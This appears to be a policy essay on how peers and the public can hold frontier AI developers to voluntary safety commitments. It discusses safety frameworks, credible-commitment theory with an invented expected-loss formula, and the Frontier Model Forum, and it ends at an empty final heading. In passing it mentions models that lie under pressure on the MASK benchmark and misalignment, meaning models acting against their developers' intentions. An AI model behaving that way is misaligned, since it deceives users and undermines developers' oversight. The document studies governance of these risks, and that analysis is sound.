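# Peer and public accountability for voluntary frontier-AI safety commitments

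## What AI companies have promised, and who can hold them to it

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the best known. Since 2023, these companies and others have publicly promised to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, to publish safety policies, and to hold back a model whose risks they cannot contain. No law required them to make most of these promises, so they are usually called voluntary commitments. Most also carry no penalty, so a company that breaks one faces consequences only if somebody notices and can do something about it.

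### What a safety framework contains

The companies' most detailed promises are in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they test for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. Each framework centers on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. The company tests each new model against these thresholds. If the model has reached one, the company must put the matching safeguards in place or hold the model back.

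OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out thresholds alongside safeguards. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has a "High" threshold, for models that make an existing danger significantly worse, and a "Critical" threshold, for models that create an unprecedented danger.

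OpenAI tests whether a new model could give a novice (someone with basic technical training) meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. If it could, the model has reached the High level. OpenAI must then bring its security up to a set standard that makes the model hard to steal, and it must have strong protections against misuse working before anyone outside the company gets access. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A model would reach the Critical level if, for example, it could carry out the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human help. OpenAI promises to stop developing such a model until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

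Everyone who makes decisions in that procedure works for OpenAI or sits on its board. The tests also require more judgment than readers might expect from the word "threshold". Anthropic's own framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), has a threshold for models that can automate AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessment than it liked. It also published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, because it had promised such reports when it launched the previous model.

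Outsiders learn about decisions like this mainly from system cards. A system card is a document that the company itself writes and publishes with a model to report the model's abilities, risks and safety tests.

### The main promises, in order

- July 2023: seven companies agreed eight commitments with the White House, including attacks on their own models to find dangerous faults ("red-teaming"), protection of the models against theft, and public reports on what the models can and cannot do, as Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, described.
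- September 2023 onwards: Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta later published their own.
- May 2024: at a summit in Seoul, the UK government announced that 16 companies, among them firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which each would publish a safety framework.
- September 2026: six American companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a White House pledge on internal controls and independent audits with no enforcement mechanism, as Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported.
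- December 2026: the same six companies set dates for carrying out the September pledge, the first on 31 December 2026 and the last on 31 January 2027, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported.

The September 2026 pledge goes by two names. President Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) use that title in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. More pledges have followed. On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation announced a set of principles that grew out of a meeting called by King Charles III (*Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026). LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. The foundation said it did not aim to prescribe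 a regulatory system.

The early promises were weak on the most important points. The 2023 commitments covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which mostly meant models that nobody had built yet. As Ee and O'Brien pointed out, the companies promised to red-team their models without saying how the results would affect the decision to release. A company could have found something alarming, released the model anyway and still kept its promise. Everyone involved seems to have seen the commitments as temporary. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which more companies agreed to that September, stated that the companies intended the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground.

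The Seoul commitments, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeat the substance of the eight White House commitments as "current best practices" and add a commitment to set risk thresholds, which had previously been one company's private policy. The 16 signatories promised to define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, to explain how they chose it, and "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that point.

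The companies also promised to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their commitments. They may withhold information if publishing it would make the models more dangerous or give away commercial secrets, and if that harm would be out of proportion to what society would gain. Even then, the commitments ask them to pass details too sensitive for the public to "trusted actors", such as their own governments, where appropriate.

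That exception matters a lot, and the company itself applies it. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, read it as a test of proportion, in which a company cannot rely on commercial sensitivity alone but has to weigh it against what society would gain from knowing. In his example, a company could state publicly that it protects its data centre well enough to meet its commitments, and tell only its government which grade of protection it has reached and how. That seems sensible, but the public would have to rely on the company's assurance because only the government would see the evidence. Whether this amounts to accountability depends on how the word is defined.

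### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and an audience, called a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wanted a narrower meaning than the one in ordinary political talk, where "accountability" covers almost anything good that a powerful body might do, so that a researcher could establish whether a given organisation was accountable. He was writing about the European Union, but his definition fits companies fairly well.

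By this definition, a system card does not make a company accountable. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition for accountability, since it makes information available but there may be no particular audience scrutinizing it. A developer can be transparent without being accountable if it publishes 200 pages of test results that nobody with any influence reads.

Bovens insists that accountability requires the possibility of a sanction, but the sanction need not be imposed or be a legal one, and bad publicity is enough. He cites Edith Cresson, a European commissioner whose public image and career fell apart under the publicity surrounding allegations of nepotism. The body that passes judgment also need not impose the sanction itself. Ombudsmen and many audit offices can expose mismanagement but usually cannot enforce a remedy, so they rely on a parliament to put pressure on the people responsible.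 This matters for AI because the people best able to find a breach rarely have any power to penalise it.

A voluntary promise does not easily meet the requirement that an actor be obliged to explain itself. Bovens rules out cases where the actor is free to give whatever account it likes, though he accepts that an obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later restatement, likewise counts moral and practical obligations alongside formal ones. A public promise can therefore create a duty to explain, but it does not stop the company from controlling the explanation.

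Anthropic's review of its first year under its own framework shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a company's account of its compliance. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, which could make a model look weaker than it is. It judged that these and other lapses posed minimal risk, and its new policy lengthened the interval between tests to six months. Anthropic disclosed more than its promise strictly required. But the company itself had found the breach, judged how serious it was and rewritten the rule, and readers had no independent way to check its judgment of the risk. Accountability would also require outsiders able to question Anthropic's explanation and put pressure on the company.

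### Peers and the public

In peer accountability, a developer answers to rival developers, their researchers or the industry's trade body. In public accountability, it answers to outsiders: the press, campaign groups, users, voters, and the governments that act for them. The two groups differ in what they can see, how they judge it and what they can do about it.

Rival companies can see more than any other outsiders. Their researchers run the same kinds of test on their own models, so they can spot a weak test in a system card that a journalist would miss. They can also share information privately. The companies that signed the July 2023 commitments promised to share with one another their safety practices and what they learned about how users get round safeguards. Ee and O'Brien noted that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after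 the announcement, partly for this purpose. Amazon, Meta and Inflection had signed the commitments but were not founding members. Competition law also limits sharing, since companies that swap sensitive information in private may look like a cartel. Belfield suggests passing the information through a third party or a government.

Self-interest makes AI developers unreliable judges of their rivals. A developer may accuse a competitor of carelessness simply to win its customers, or keep quiet because it is neglecting the same precautions. Rivals can criticise, stop cooperating, recruit the other company's staff, or raise or lower their own standards in response, but they cannot order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

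The public can impose heavier penalties than a company's peers can, because customers can leave, injured parties can sue and legislators can turn a promise into a law. Its main problem is finding out in time, since it sees much less than peers do and usually sees it late. Belfield suggests that before training begins, a company could announce which internal and external teams will test the model and how many weeks they will have. After release, anyone could compare the plan with what happened, even without technical skill.

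Most audiences are easy to sort into one group or the other, but some are hard to sort, and people now place a lot of hope in those.

An employee who resigns in protest, as safety staff at Anthropic and OpenAI did in the autumn of 2026, has seen the company's conduct from the inside and clearly judged it, but a single departure does little harm to a large company. Further pressure can come from peers, if researchers elsewhere decide they would rather not work there, or from the public, if reporters and legislators take up the story. The employee is more a witness than an audience, much like Bovens's ombudsman. Staff can also be witnesses without leaving. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on internal emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Companies would naturally prefer to hear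 complaints internally, and in March 2026 Anthropic published a policy that offers staff protection against retaliation and wider channels for reporting suspected breaches of its framework. Internal reporting may well correct mistakes sooner than press coverage would, but complaints kept inside the company do not reach peers or the public.

A government that reviews models in secret is harder to categorize. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary testing scheme. Officials would run classified tests on advanced models and might have access to them for up to 30 days, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). In August the White House discussed the scheme's framework with leading developers but declined to release it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Fortune,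 2026). Smaller AI companies were also unhappy, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). In September a coalition of advocates asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The relationship between the company and the government can meet every part of Bovens's definition. Officials see the model, ask questions, reach a verdict and can impose consequences. In June, Fortune reported, the government had effectively taken two Anthropic models off the market through export controls until the company improved their security. No rival or newspaper could have done that. Judged by its audience, this is public accountability, since the government acts for the voters. But the public knew less about the rules than the big developers in the room in August. Voters cannot see which standard the officials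 applied or whether they applied it evenly, so they have no good way to hold the government to account.

Evaluators paid by the company they evaluate will matter soonest. Under the White House pledge, each of the six signatories is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. LaCasse observed that it is also not known what would happen to a company that missed the hiring deadline. Such an auditor, who is neither a rival nor a member of the public, sees what the client agrees to show and may want the contract renewed. A company can also have leverage over an unpaid evaluator whose work depends on access the company could withdraw.

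An audit the company pays for can still count as public accountability, since Bovens accepts even voluntary audits as a source of obligation. Whether it does depends on who chooses the evaluator and who reads the findings. In April 2026, Anthropic changed its rules so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's management, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must be allowed to approve the reviewers. The managers therefore no longer fully control the choice, though it is still made within Anthropic's own structure. An auditor who reports only to the managers is closer to a consultant, while one who reports to a board committee makes the managers answerable to the board, which has some value. But the audit counts as public accountability only if people outside the company can read what the auditor found, including the parts the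 company would rather have left out.

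## What makes a voluntary promise credible

An audience that can punish a company for breaking a promise will deter it only if the punishment is likely enough and large enough to outweigh what the company would gain. Economists and political scientists study this as a problem of commitment. A commitment is credible if the party that made it will still have a reason to honour it when the time comes.

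### Binding oneself

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that people can gain by giving up some of their own freedom of choice. His simplest example is the sale of a house. A buyer thinks the house is worth $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows the buyer would go higher, so announcing a limit of $16,000 doesn't help. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price, he would gain less than $4,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. Once the seller sees the bet, he has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

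This arrangement is easy to spoil. If the buyer had bet that he would pay no more than "a reasonable price", he could pay $18,000 and call it reasonable. If the third person could never learn the sale price, the buyer could pay any amount without losing the bet. A forfeit of $500 would be too small to stop him. Schelling also noted that the seller might find the third person and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet.

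Each of these failures has a counterpart in AI safety, which gives four conditions for a credible promise:

1. The promise is specific enough that somebody could show the company had broken it.
2. Somebody who matters to the company can see a breach.
3. A breach costs the company more than it gains.
4. The company cannot cheaply rewrite the promise before it bites.

Schelling gives a real example of the first failure. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the programme of aid to post-war Europe, announced that it would give more money to countries with sound policies. It had not settled what each country would otherwise have received, so nobody could check afterwards whether sound policies had earned a country more money, and the promise was hard to believe.

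The house buyer also has a counterparty who can collect, which an AI company usually lacks. Schelling described the right to be sued as the power to make a promise, since nobody lends to a borrower who cannot be taken to court. Apart from the few duties that legislators have written into law, frontier AI developers have given nobody the right to sue them over their safety promises. They have mostly pledged their reputations instead. Schelling thought reputation could be a strong pledge, but only if both the promise and the outcome are public.

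### Tying hands and paying in advance

A company can also try to prove its good intentions by spending money. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished this from making a public promise. Leaders "tie their hands" when they create an audience that will punish them for backing down, and they "sink costs" when they pay up front, such as by mobilising troops. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the distinction to AI in 2023. A public commitment to test models ties a company's hands, and a large investment in testing facilities sinks costs.

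Signalling and commitment are easy to confuse because both make a company look serious. A signal is evidence of what its managers want today, whereas a commitment penalises them for changing their minds (Martin 2010, *International Institutions*). A safety team's budget and an expensive testing laboratory are mostly signals, because the company has spent the money whether or not it goes on to release a dangerous model.

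In Fearon's mathematical model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, and they never bluff, though he conceded that real leaders do not always fit the model. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) tested how people respond to such signals in a series of experiments. When a signal tied the sender's hands at a low cost, people found it no more believable than one that cost nothing. Belief jumped only when the cost was high, and sunk costs followed the same pattern. But a cost that the sender incurs now and can recover by keeping its word improved credibility even when it was small. A deposit that a company got back after a clean audit would be a cost of this kind.

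Quek studied signals in international politics, and customers or legislators may react differently to a company. But if the result carries over, a safety framework is about as credible as a press release when the only consequence of breaching it would be a week of bad press.

### The condition as a formula

The third condition can be written as an inequality. A company keeps its promise if

$$G < \sum_i p_i L_i$$

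where *G* is what the company gains from the breach, *p* is the chance that a given audience sees it, and *L* is the loss that audience can then impose. The company multiplies the two for each audience and adds up the results.

In an invented example, a company would gain 100 arbitrary units by releasing a model before finishing the tests it promised. Its peers are quite likely to notice but can do little about it. The public probably won't notice, but could do the company a lot of damage.

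| Audience | Chance of seeing the breach | Loss it can impose | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers | 0.6 | 50 | 30 |
| Public | 0.2 | 300 | 60 |
| Total | | | 90 |

The expected loss of 90 is less than the gain of 100, so the company breaks its promise. If the public's chance of seeing the breach rises to 0.3, the public's part of the expected loss rises to 90 and the total rises to 120, which is more than the gain, so the company keeps its promise.

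The public's chance of noticing a broken promise only has to pass 0.23 to make keeping the promise the better choice. The peers' chance would have to rise from 0.6 to more than 0.8 to have the same effect. On these numbers, informing the public, which is powerful but rarely looks, is much more useful than informing peers, who are already watching but have little power.

The example assumes that peers and the public don't share information, but in practice a rival's researcher who spots a skipped test may tell a reporter. Suppose peers who see the breach tip off the public one time in five. The public's chance of finding out then rises from 0.2 to about 0.3, which is enough to make the promise credible even though peers impose no extra penalty. Peers may therefore matter more for informing the public than for the penalties they impose.

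Managers may also care about safety for its own sake. If breaking the promise would trouble them as much as a loss of 15, the company keeps it even in the first version of the example, because 90 plus 15 is more than 100. Outsiders would take a risk by relying on this, because the people in charge can leave or their aims can change. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this the "type shift" problem. They discuss how the United States could promise not to use powerful AI against other countries, but a company's managers can change at least as quickly as a government's officials.

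Some losses fall on the whole industry. Suppose a scandal makes customers stop trusting all five AI companies in a market, and each company loses 60. The industry loses 300, but the company that caused the scandal counts only its own 60, so *L* in the formula must be the loss to that company alone. This makes breaches more tempting than if the culprit bore the full loss, and it gives the other four companies a reason to monitor the fifth.

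The formula's most serious omission is probably time. It has a single fixed *G*, but a company usually makes a safety promise when it has little to gain by breaking it, and has to honour it when it has a very valuable model ready to sell. Patell and Guest call the equivalent problem for states "power shift". A penalty that looks huge today may look trivial beside the gains from much more powerful AI. In the example, the promise backed by an expected loss of 120 fails once the gain passes 120, even if every audience is as watchful as before. Competition can also raise *G*, since a delay costs more when a rival is about to release a similar model.

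### A precise promise and a vague one

In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic says it "will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." These reports describe the dangers of the company's models and explain why it went ahead with them. In its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized".

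Anthropic's promise does well on the first two conditions. If six months pass without a report, Anthropic has broken the promise, and anyone can tell. But Anthropic still decides which of its unreleased models are risky enough to include, apart from any that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, which it must always cover. An outsider could not easily discover that a report had left out a model.

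A breach of OpenAI's commitment would be much harder to show, because a critic would have to know how much risk remained and persuade others that it was too much, while OpenAI itself decides what counts as sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, called the standard "super vague" and said it was unclear what level of assurance would be enough. The framework lists kinds of safeguard that outsiders can look for. But if OpenAI released a High model with weak safeguards, people would probably argue about the word "sufficiently" rather than agree that the company had broken a promise.

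On the third condition, the comparison is less flattering to Anthropic. A late report would embarrass the company a little, but it would gain little by skipping one, so a small penalty is enough. OpenAI's promise is more important but weaker. It could require the company to hold back a finished product, perhaps for months, while rivals sell theirs, so OpenAI would gain far more from a breach. A breach would also be far harder to prove.

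Schelling observed that when people cannot see whether someone has done what they want, they often have to settle for a promise about something they can see. For example, a corrupt politician who cannot watch a bribed voter inside the booth may make payment depend on winning the election. Similarly, outsiders can see whether a company publishes its reports on time, but the company could meet every deadline while its models grew more dangerous. Schelling also advised splitting one large promise into a series of small ones, so that each side can test the other's good faith without risking much. Regular reports split a commitment in this way, whereas a capability threshold may require nothing for years and then a very expensive delay.

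The fourth condition is a problem for both companies. A company may be more likely to rewrite a precise promise, because a breach is harder to deny. Anthropic, for example, responded to missing a testing deadline in 2024 by lengthening the interval between tests.

### Does the power to rewrite make every promise empty?

A company that writes its own safety framework can release itself from it, whereas Schelling's buyer needed someone else to release him from his bet. Many critics think this difference is enough to show that the company's promise isn't credible. Schelling defined the buyer's tactic as an "irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice", and by that definition no safety framework is a commitment.

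Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". The policy's change log records several earlier retreats. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for the next level of danger by the time it had built models at the current one, because it thought the rule too complicated. Two months later it narrowed its standard for protecting models against theft, so that its safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders.

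The timing of a revision can be more worrying than its content. In May 2026 OpenAI described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of how it managed the most serious risks. In August its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, which would trigger its promise to halt development. On the same day, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching those thresholds. This doesn't show that OpenAI meant to weaken the framework. Much of the text dated from 2023, and the company was adding monitoring and introducing safeguards earlier in development. But the fourth condition is meant to rule out reopening a promise just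 as it is about to take effect.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, makes a deeper objection that would apply even if the companies never broke or weakened a promise. It rests on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that one party dominates another if it has an uncontrolled power to interfere in the other's life, whether or not it uses that power. A slave with a kind master, for example, is still dominated. Rost argues that people affected by frontier AI similarly depend on a company's goodwill, because they have no practical means of challenging its decision to release a model or change its rules. More transparency would not solve this, because the company would still write the standard, run the tests and interpret the results. Rost calls this "self-referential opacity".

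Rost rated six ways of governing AI against six requirements, and voluntary commitments did worst. They failed on legitimacy, accountability, non-domination and resilience, and were "strained" on the other two. Rost acknowledges that he made all the ratings himself using his own framework, so the exact scores deserve little weight. Some of the claims behind them are also too strong. For example, he writes that no institution can compel a frontier developer to withdraw a model, but within months the US government had used export controls to do roughly that to Anthropic, though it was not enforcing Anthropic's own policy and the public had no part in the decision. Rost's objection about domination still holds, because it concerns who gets to write the promise, and the penalties in the formula only affect whether a company keeps it.

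Defenders of voluntary commitments have a better reply to the narrower charge that commitments are empty because companies can revise them. Everyone can see a published revision, so the chance of detection is 1, compared with only 0.3 for a secret breach in the invented example. Audiences could therefore deter the company from weakening its policy with a combined penalty of just over 100, less than a third of the 350 they could impose for a secret breach.

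Outsiders do notice when companies weaken their commitments. OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) to "publicly acknowledge" any loosening of its safeguards in response to a rival's release, and within days Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) accused Anthropic of having "quietly gutted" its central safeguard that February. "Quietly" seems wrong, since Anthropic published the new text with its reasons, and Karnofsky defended it publicly.

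It is much less clear that being seen to break a promise hurts a company enough to deter it. In 2018, after protests by its staff, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. The pledge was famous and fairly specific, but Google removed it in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025), used the case to argue that companies can abandon a promise whenever they like with minimal immediate repercussions. He also thought that commitments put a company's reputation at stake, but only if governments and the public keep paying attention.

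Companies that openly revise their commitments may face little punishment because they give reasons, some of them good. Anthropic said, plausibly, that its three-month deadline had led staff to test frequently rather than thoroughly. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, though GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. Schelling had noticed that anyone retreating from a commitment needs an excuse, ideally a reinterpretation that the other side finds persuasive. If an audience can't tell whether a revision is sensible or merely convenient, it will probably not punish the company very hard in either case.

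A company could make its promises harder to rewrite while keeping the right to correct mistakes. In another version of the house sale, Schelling imagined a buyer's agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. The board can still change its mind, but not in time to affect the sale. A safety framework could have a similar delay, with stricter rules taking effect at once and weaker ones only after, say, six months. Anthropic's policy requires its board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the company only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so a weaker rule can apply before critics have had time to read it.

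## Reputation among competitors

Rival developers cannot order a company to keep its promises. Any pressure from them must come through the example they set, the staff they can hire away, their researchers' public statements, and the companies' arrangements to share information and test one another's models.

### The race to the top

When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it hoped that other companies would introduce similar policies and that these would become industry standards or shape laws. It calls this a "race to the top".

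It isn't obvious why a rival would join such a race, since safeguards cost money and time. Wildeford described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma: they all do better if they are all careful, but each gains by cutting corners while the others don't. Some invented payoffs for one company show the problem:

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3 | 0 |
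| Company cuts corners | 4 | 1 |

The company gets more by cutting corners, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so each ends up with 1 when each could have had 3.

Now suppose a company looks bad when it is visibly less careful than its rival, and this reduces its payoff by 2. The 4 in the table drops to 2, so a company with a careful rival does better by being careful too. One company can then go first and expect the other to follow.

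The same payoffs also allow a race to the bottom. If the rival cuts corners, the company does better by cutting corners too, because nobody looks bad by comparison, so a leader that weakens its safeguards can lead others to do the same. In these payoffs, the gain from carelessness is only 1, so mild embarrassment outweighs it. A gain that small may be realistic when the commitment is to publish a policy, but not when it is to hold back a finished model.

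Anthropic (2026) reported in its February review of the policy that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months of its own. Some companies had also built classifiers that screen requests and answers to block help with biological weapons. GovAI counted 11 companies that had adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic, and thought many of them had modeled theirs on Anthropic's.

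Anthropic has an obvious reason to rate its own influence highly, but it also reported a failure. It had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous capability threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low but didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic therefore had a policy that its rivals could copy, but no proof of danger that would justify a costly delay.

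In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective, provided that the cost is comparable. GovAI welcomed this promise and encouraged other companies to copy it. Some frameworks also let a company loosen its safeguards when its rivals do.

By July 2026, AI companies were mostly weakening their safety commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a report by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, which found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments. They may have been copying one another or responding to the same commercial pressure.

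### Imitation or a deadline?

Government pressure, rather than imitation of Anthropic, may explain the spread of safety frameworks. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the 16 signatories agreed to publish theirs by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. If companies were imitating Anthropic, frameworks should have spread gradually, probably starting with its closest competitors, rather than clustering around the Paris summit as they would if companies were responding to the deadline.

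| First framework | Company | Months after Anthropic's | Summit that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | 0 | None |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | 3 | None |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 8 | Seoul |
| February 2025 | Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (draft) | 17 | Paris |

The table's February 2025 row comes from Wildeford, who was writing from the Paris summit. G42 is based in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI is Elon Musk's AI company. The table covers eight of the 12 companies in GovAI's count, so at least five of the 12 published around the summit.

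The strongest evidence of imitation comes from OpenAI, a direct competitor that published its framework within three months of Anthropic's, before anyone had set a deadline. But OpenAI might have been planning a framework anyway, since it had signed the White House commitments that July. The evidence for Google DeepMind is weaker. Its framework came eight months after Anthropic's, which is longer than "a few months" usually means, and in the same month that Google signed a promise to have one. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had known of Anthropic's example for well over a year but published when the deadline arrived, which is hard to explain by peer pressure.

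The deadline doesn't explain what the companies wrote. The governments in Seoul asked for risk thresholds and a commitment to stop if safeguards fell short, and Anthropic had already published a policy built on both. That policy probably influenced both the governments' request and the companies' replies. Peer influence therefore seems fairly strong on the content of the frameworks but weak on most companies' decision to publish one.

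Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, but a year after the Paris summit, which was the deadline, GovAI counted only 12 companies with similar frameworks. At least four signatories must have missed the deadline by a year or more, and the commitments carried no penalty for doing so.

### Researchers who can leave or speak out

Few people know how to train or test a frontier model, and some of them care a great deal about safety. A company with a reputation for carelessness may have to pay these people more, or lose them to a rival. This gives companies a self-interested reason to keep their promises even when customers aren't watching.

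The evidence that this works is limited. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that OpenAI was rethinking several safety strategies in response to fears among its employees and others. That suggests managers listened to staff, but not that they feared losing them to a more careful competitor. Google's staff won the 2018 pledge on weapons by protesting, but according to Wildeford, Google later dismissed employees who protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel.

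Competition for researchers could even make the least careful companies less safe. If the people who worry most about safety all move to the most careful developer, the careless companies lose the staff most likely to object from inside.

Researchers can also criticise a rival while staying at their own company. In July 2025 xAI released its model Grok 4 without a system card. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless", as Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reported. Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and even the Chinese company DeepSeek usually published system cards. He also objected to Grok's "companion mode", which he thought amplified the worst problems of emotional dependence on chatbots.

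xAI did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether a system card existed. Fortune also noted that critics had recently faulted Google and OpenAI for releasing models before their system cards were ready. Barak was therefore attacking a worse version of something his own employer had done. This might make readers suspicious of his motives, but it has no bearing on whether he was right, since anyone could check that xAI had published nothing.

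About six weeks after the release, in August 2025, xAI published its first system card and a finished version of the framework it had drafted for Paris. The blog ailabwatch concluded in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the framework did very little to reduce risk. To guard against misalignment, in which models act contrary to their developers' intentions, xAI promised to keep the "dishonesty rate" below 50 per cent on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model lies under pressure, so a model that lied 49 per cent of the time would pass. ailabwatch added that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic forms of misalignment.

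At most, the rivals' criticism got xAI to publish something, and several other things could have prompted it to do so. Reporters were asking questions, xAI had not yet finalized its February draft, and the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply that same August. The documents also did not signal a lasting change. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade and moved it from fourth place to seventh.

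### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

The Frontier Model Forum, a trade body that four developers founded in 2023, now has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its entry conditions resemble a short safety standard. According to its *Membership* page, an applicant must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of frontier models. It must also support outside research, help fund the Forum's work for at least three years, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release.

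The Forum could use these conditions to keep a careless company out, but it has much less power over existing members. The published criteria list no penalty, such as suspension or expulsion, for a member that stops meeting them. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page, members' representatives make up the board and members' fees fund the organisation. If one member broke its promises, its competitors would have to judge it, presumably with its own representative present, and the Forum would lose a fee by expelling it. The Forum also has no authority to stop a release or impose a fine. Its members do better than non-members in the July 2026 ratings, but this may be because careful companies are more likely to join.

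The Frontier Model Forum's main achievement so far is an information-sharing agreement that its members signed in March 2025. It covers model weaknesses such as "jailbreaks" (inputs that get round safeguards), threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also announced plans to try sharing with developers outside the Forum.

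Sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum probably makes models safer, but it does little to make the companies answer to one another. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for what members learn, including better safeguards, better tests and safety research, but not exposing another member's broken promise. A company that discovered through the Forum that a rival had ignored a serious flaw would apparently have to keep quiet about it. The full agreement isn't public, and a commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* noted that outsiders therefore can't tell how the Forum would enforce it, if at all.

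The Forum chose this design deliberately. It separates information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a government authority that something has gone wrong. It argues that companies will share less if doing so could expose them to penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. That seems right, particularly for near misses that no law would require them to report. But members speak candidly because the Forum does not punish them for what they reveal, so an organisation that wanted to discipline them would need another source of information. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a separate standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

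### Testing one another's models

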